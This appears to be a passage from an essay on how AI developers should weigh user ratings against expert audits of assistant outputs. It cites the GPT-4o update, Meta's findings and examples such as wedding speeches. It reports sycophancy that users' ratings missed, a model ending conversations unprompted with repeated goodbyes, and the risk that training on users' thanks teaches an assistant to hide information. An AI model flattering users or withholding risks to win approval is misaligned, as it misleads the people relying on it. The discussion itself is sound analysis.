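A serious argument against extensive auditing is that the user's reaction may be the best standard available for some requests. When someone asks for a poem or a friendlier email, no later event, such as a missed flight or a failed test, can show which version was right. Han and colleagues' objection to paid annotators also applies to checkers, because an audit of style mainly compares the user's taste with the checker's.

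Under the threshold formula, a developer who verifies more than half of the outputs overrides any preference that users express, because the difference between *b* and *a* can never exceed 1. This is useful when the checkers have the airline's records. If they have only their own opinions about tone, verifying that many outputs would make every user's assistant write the way the checkers like.

OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement on the GPT-4o update that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. But it later described expert testing as partly a matter of "judgment and taste", and those testers had noticed something wrong that didn't show up in users' ratings. OpenAI concluded that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. A developer can therefore use its judgement to question what users' ratings mean without assuming that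 its taste is better than theirs.

In Meta's results, some of the fall in helpfulness could reflect a difference in taste, because the annotators' guidelines may give too little weight to warmth. The repeated goodbyes are harder to defend, because the user hadn't asked to end the conversation. Hearts are also so rare that a model trained on them may not reflect what most users want.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by auditing only the parts of an answer that can be factually right or wrong. For a wedding speech, a checker can confirm the couple's names and the year they met, and leave the jokes to the person giving the speech. For the question about returning a coat, a checker can compare the answer with the shop's rules, and let the customer decide whether the wording was too blunt.

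This separation doesn't always work, because leaving something out can be a matter of both style and substance. Someone who asks for encouragement before quitting a job may prefer a reply that doesn't mention the risks. Training the assistant to always mention them would override that preference, but if the developer trains it on the person's thanks, it may learn to hide information that other people need. The assistant could ask beforehand whether the person wants to hear the risks, and the developer could ask some months later whether the reply left out anything important. The developer would still be relying on the user's own judgement, but by then the user would know how the decision had turned out.
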